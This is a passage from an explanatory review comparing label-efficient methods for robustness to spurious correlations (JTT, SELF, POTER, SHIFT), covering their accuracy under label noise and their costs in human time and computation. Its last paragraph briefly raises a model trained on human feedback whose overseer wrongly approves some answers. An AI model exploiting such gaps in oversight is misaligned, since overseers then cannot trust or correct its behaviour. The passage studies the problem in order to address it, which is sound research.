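A small number of true labels can be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images, a tenth of its full size, and JTT still scored 86.9%. With half as many images, its score fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 validation images worked as well as the full set of nearly 20,000. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images also tested on Waterbirds, uses ten hand-labelled images per group to estimate the remaining cue labels. It still beat its baseline when 20% of the hand labels were wrong.

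In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a few labelled images to set the training weights directly. They build a reference set mostly from rare groups, then match each class's training images to it so that the total difference between matched images is as small as possible. An image gets a low weight if the training set has too many like it compared with the reference set. Their method, POTER, scored 90.9% on Waterbirds with 599 reference images and 89.8% with about 60. The 60 don't seem to include the labelled images they used to choose settings.

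POTER still scored 89.3% when Jo and colleagues used no group labels. They think this is partly because the Waterbirds validation set covers the groups fairly evenly. Someone had to know the groups to build such a set, so the choice of images still provided group information. A validation set with the same correlation as the training data would probably help much less.

Methods that learn from mistakes also need correct class labels, because a correct prediction on a mislabeled example counts as a mistake. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) introduced SELF, which retrains the last layer on a few informative examples and comes close to DFR without group labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 20% of the Waterbirds training labels, worst-group accuracy was 6.0% for JTT, 14.7% for SELF, 54.3% for group DRO and 87.9% for POTER.

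### Comparing the costs

How SHIFT's cost compares with that of labelling depends on how many labels the alternative needs. Suppose that labelling the cue in one example, or judging one edited image, takes five seconds, and that reading a latent takes two minutes (both times are invented):

| Task | Items | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label the CelebA training set | 162,770 | 226 hours |
| Label the Waterbirds training set | 4,795 | 6.7 hours |
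| Judge CFKD's edits of 1,000 images | 4,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Read SHIFT's latents for Pythia | 67 | 2.2 hours |
| Read SHIFT's latents for Gemma | 46 | 1.5 hours |
| Label a small Waterbirds validation set | 119 | 10 minutes |

On these assumptions, SHIFT takes much less of a person's time than labelling a whole training set for group DRO, but more than labelling a small validation set for JTT. The reading time doesn't grow with the dataset. But a new classifier may use different latents, which someone would have to read, whereas group labels can be reused for any classifier trained on the same data. Marks and colleagues also warn that different people may judge the same latent differently.

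SHIFT's main computational demand is training the SAEs, which Marks and colleagues describe as large but needed only once per model. For Gemma, they used free, ready-made SAEs. With SAEs available, Yin and colleagues ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B in about 18 minutes. JTT trains a network twice for every combination of settings it tries. Retraining the last layer takes far less computation. On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds for SELF's retraining and less than a tenth of a second for calculating POTER's weights, not counting the training of the network itself.

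Group labels for the biographies take almost no work to produce, because a script can infer a person's gender from the pronouns. The ambiguous set lacks male nurses only because the experimenters left them out. Anyone building a real classifier could probably find a few dozen in less time than it takes to inspect 67 latents.

Marks and colleagues had harder cases in mind. One is a dataset in which each class comes from a different source, such as a different hospital. Another is a language model trained on human feedback in which the overseer's approval and good behaviour always coincide. A counterexample would be an answer that the overseer wrongly approves of, so the overseer can't be relied on to label it.
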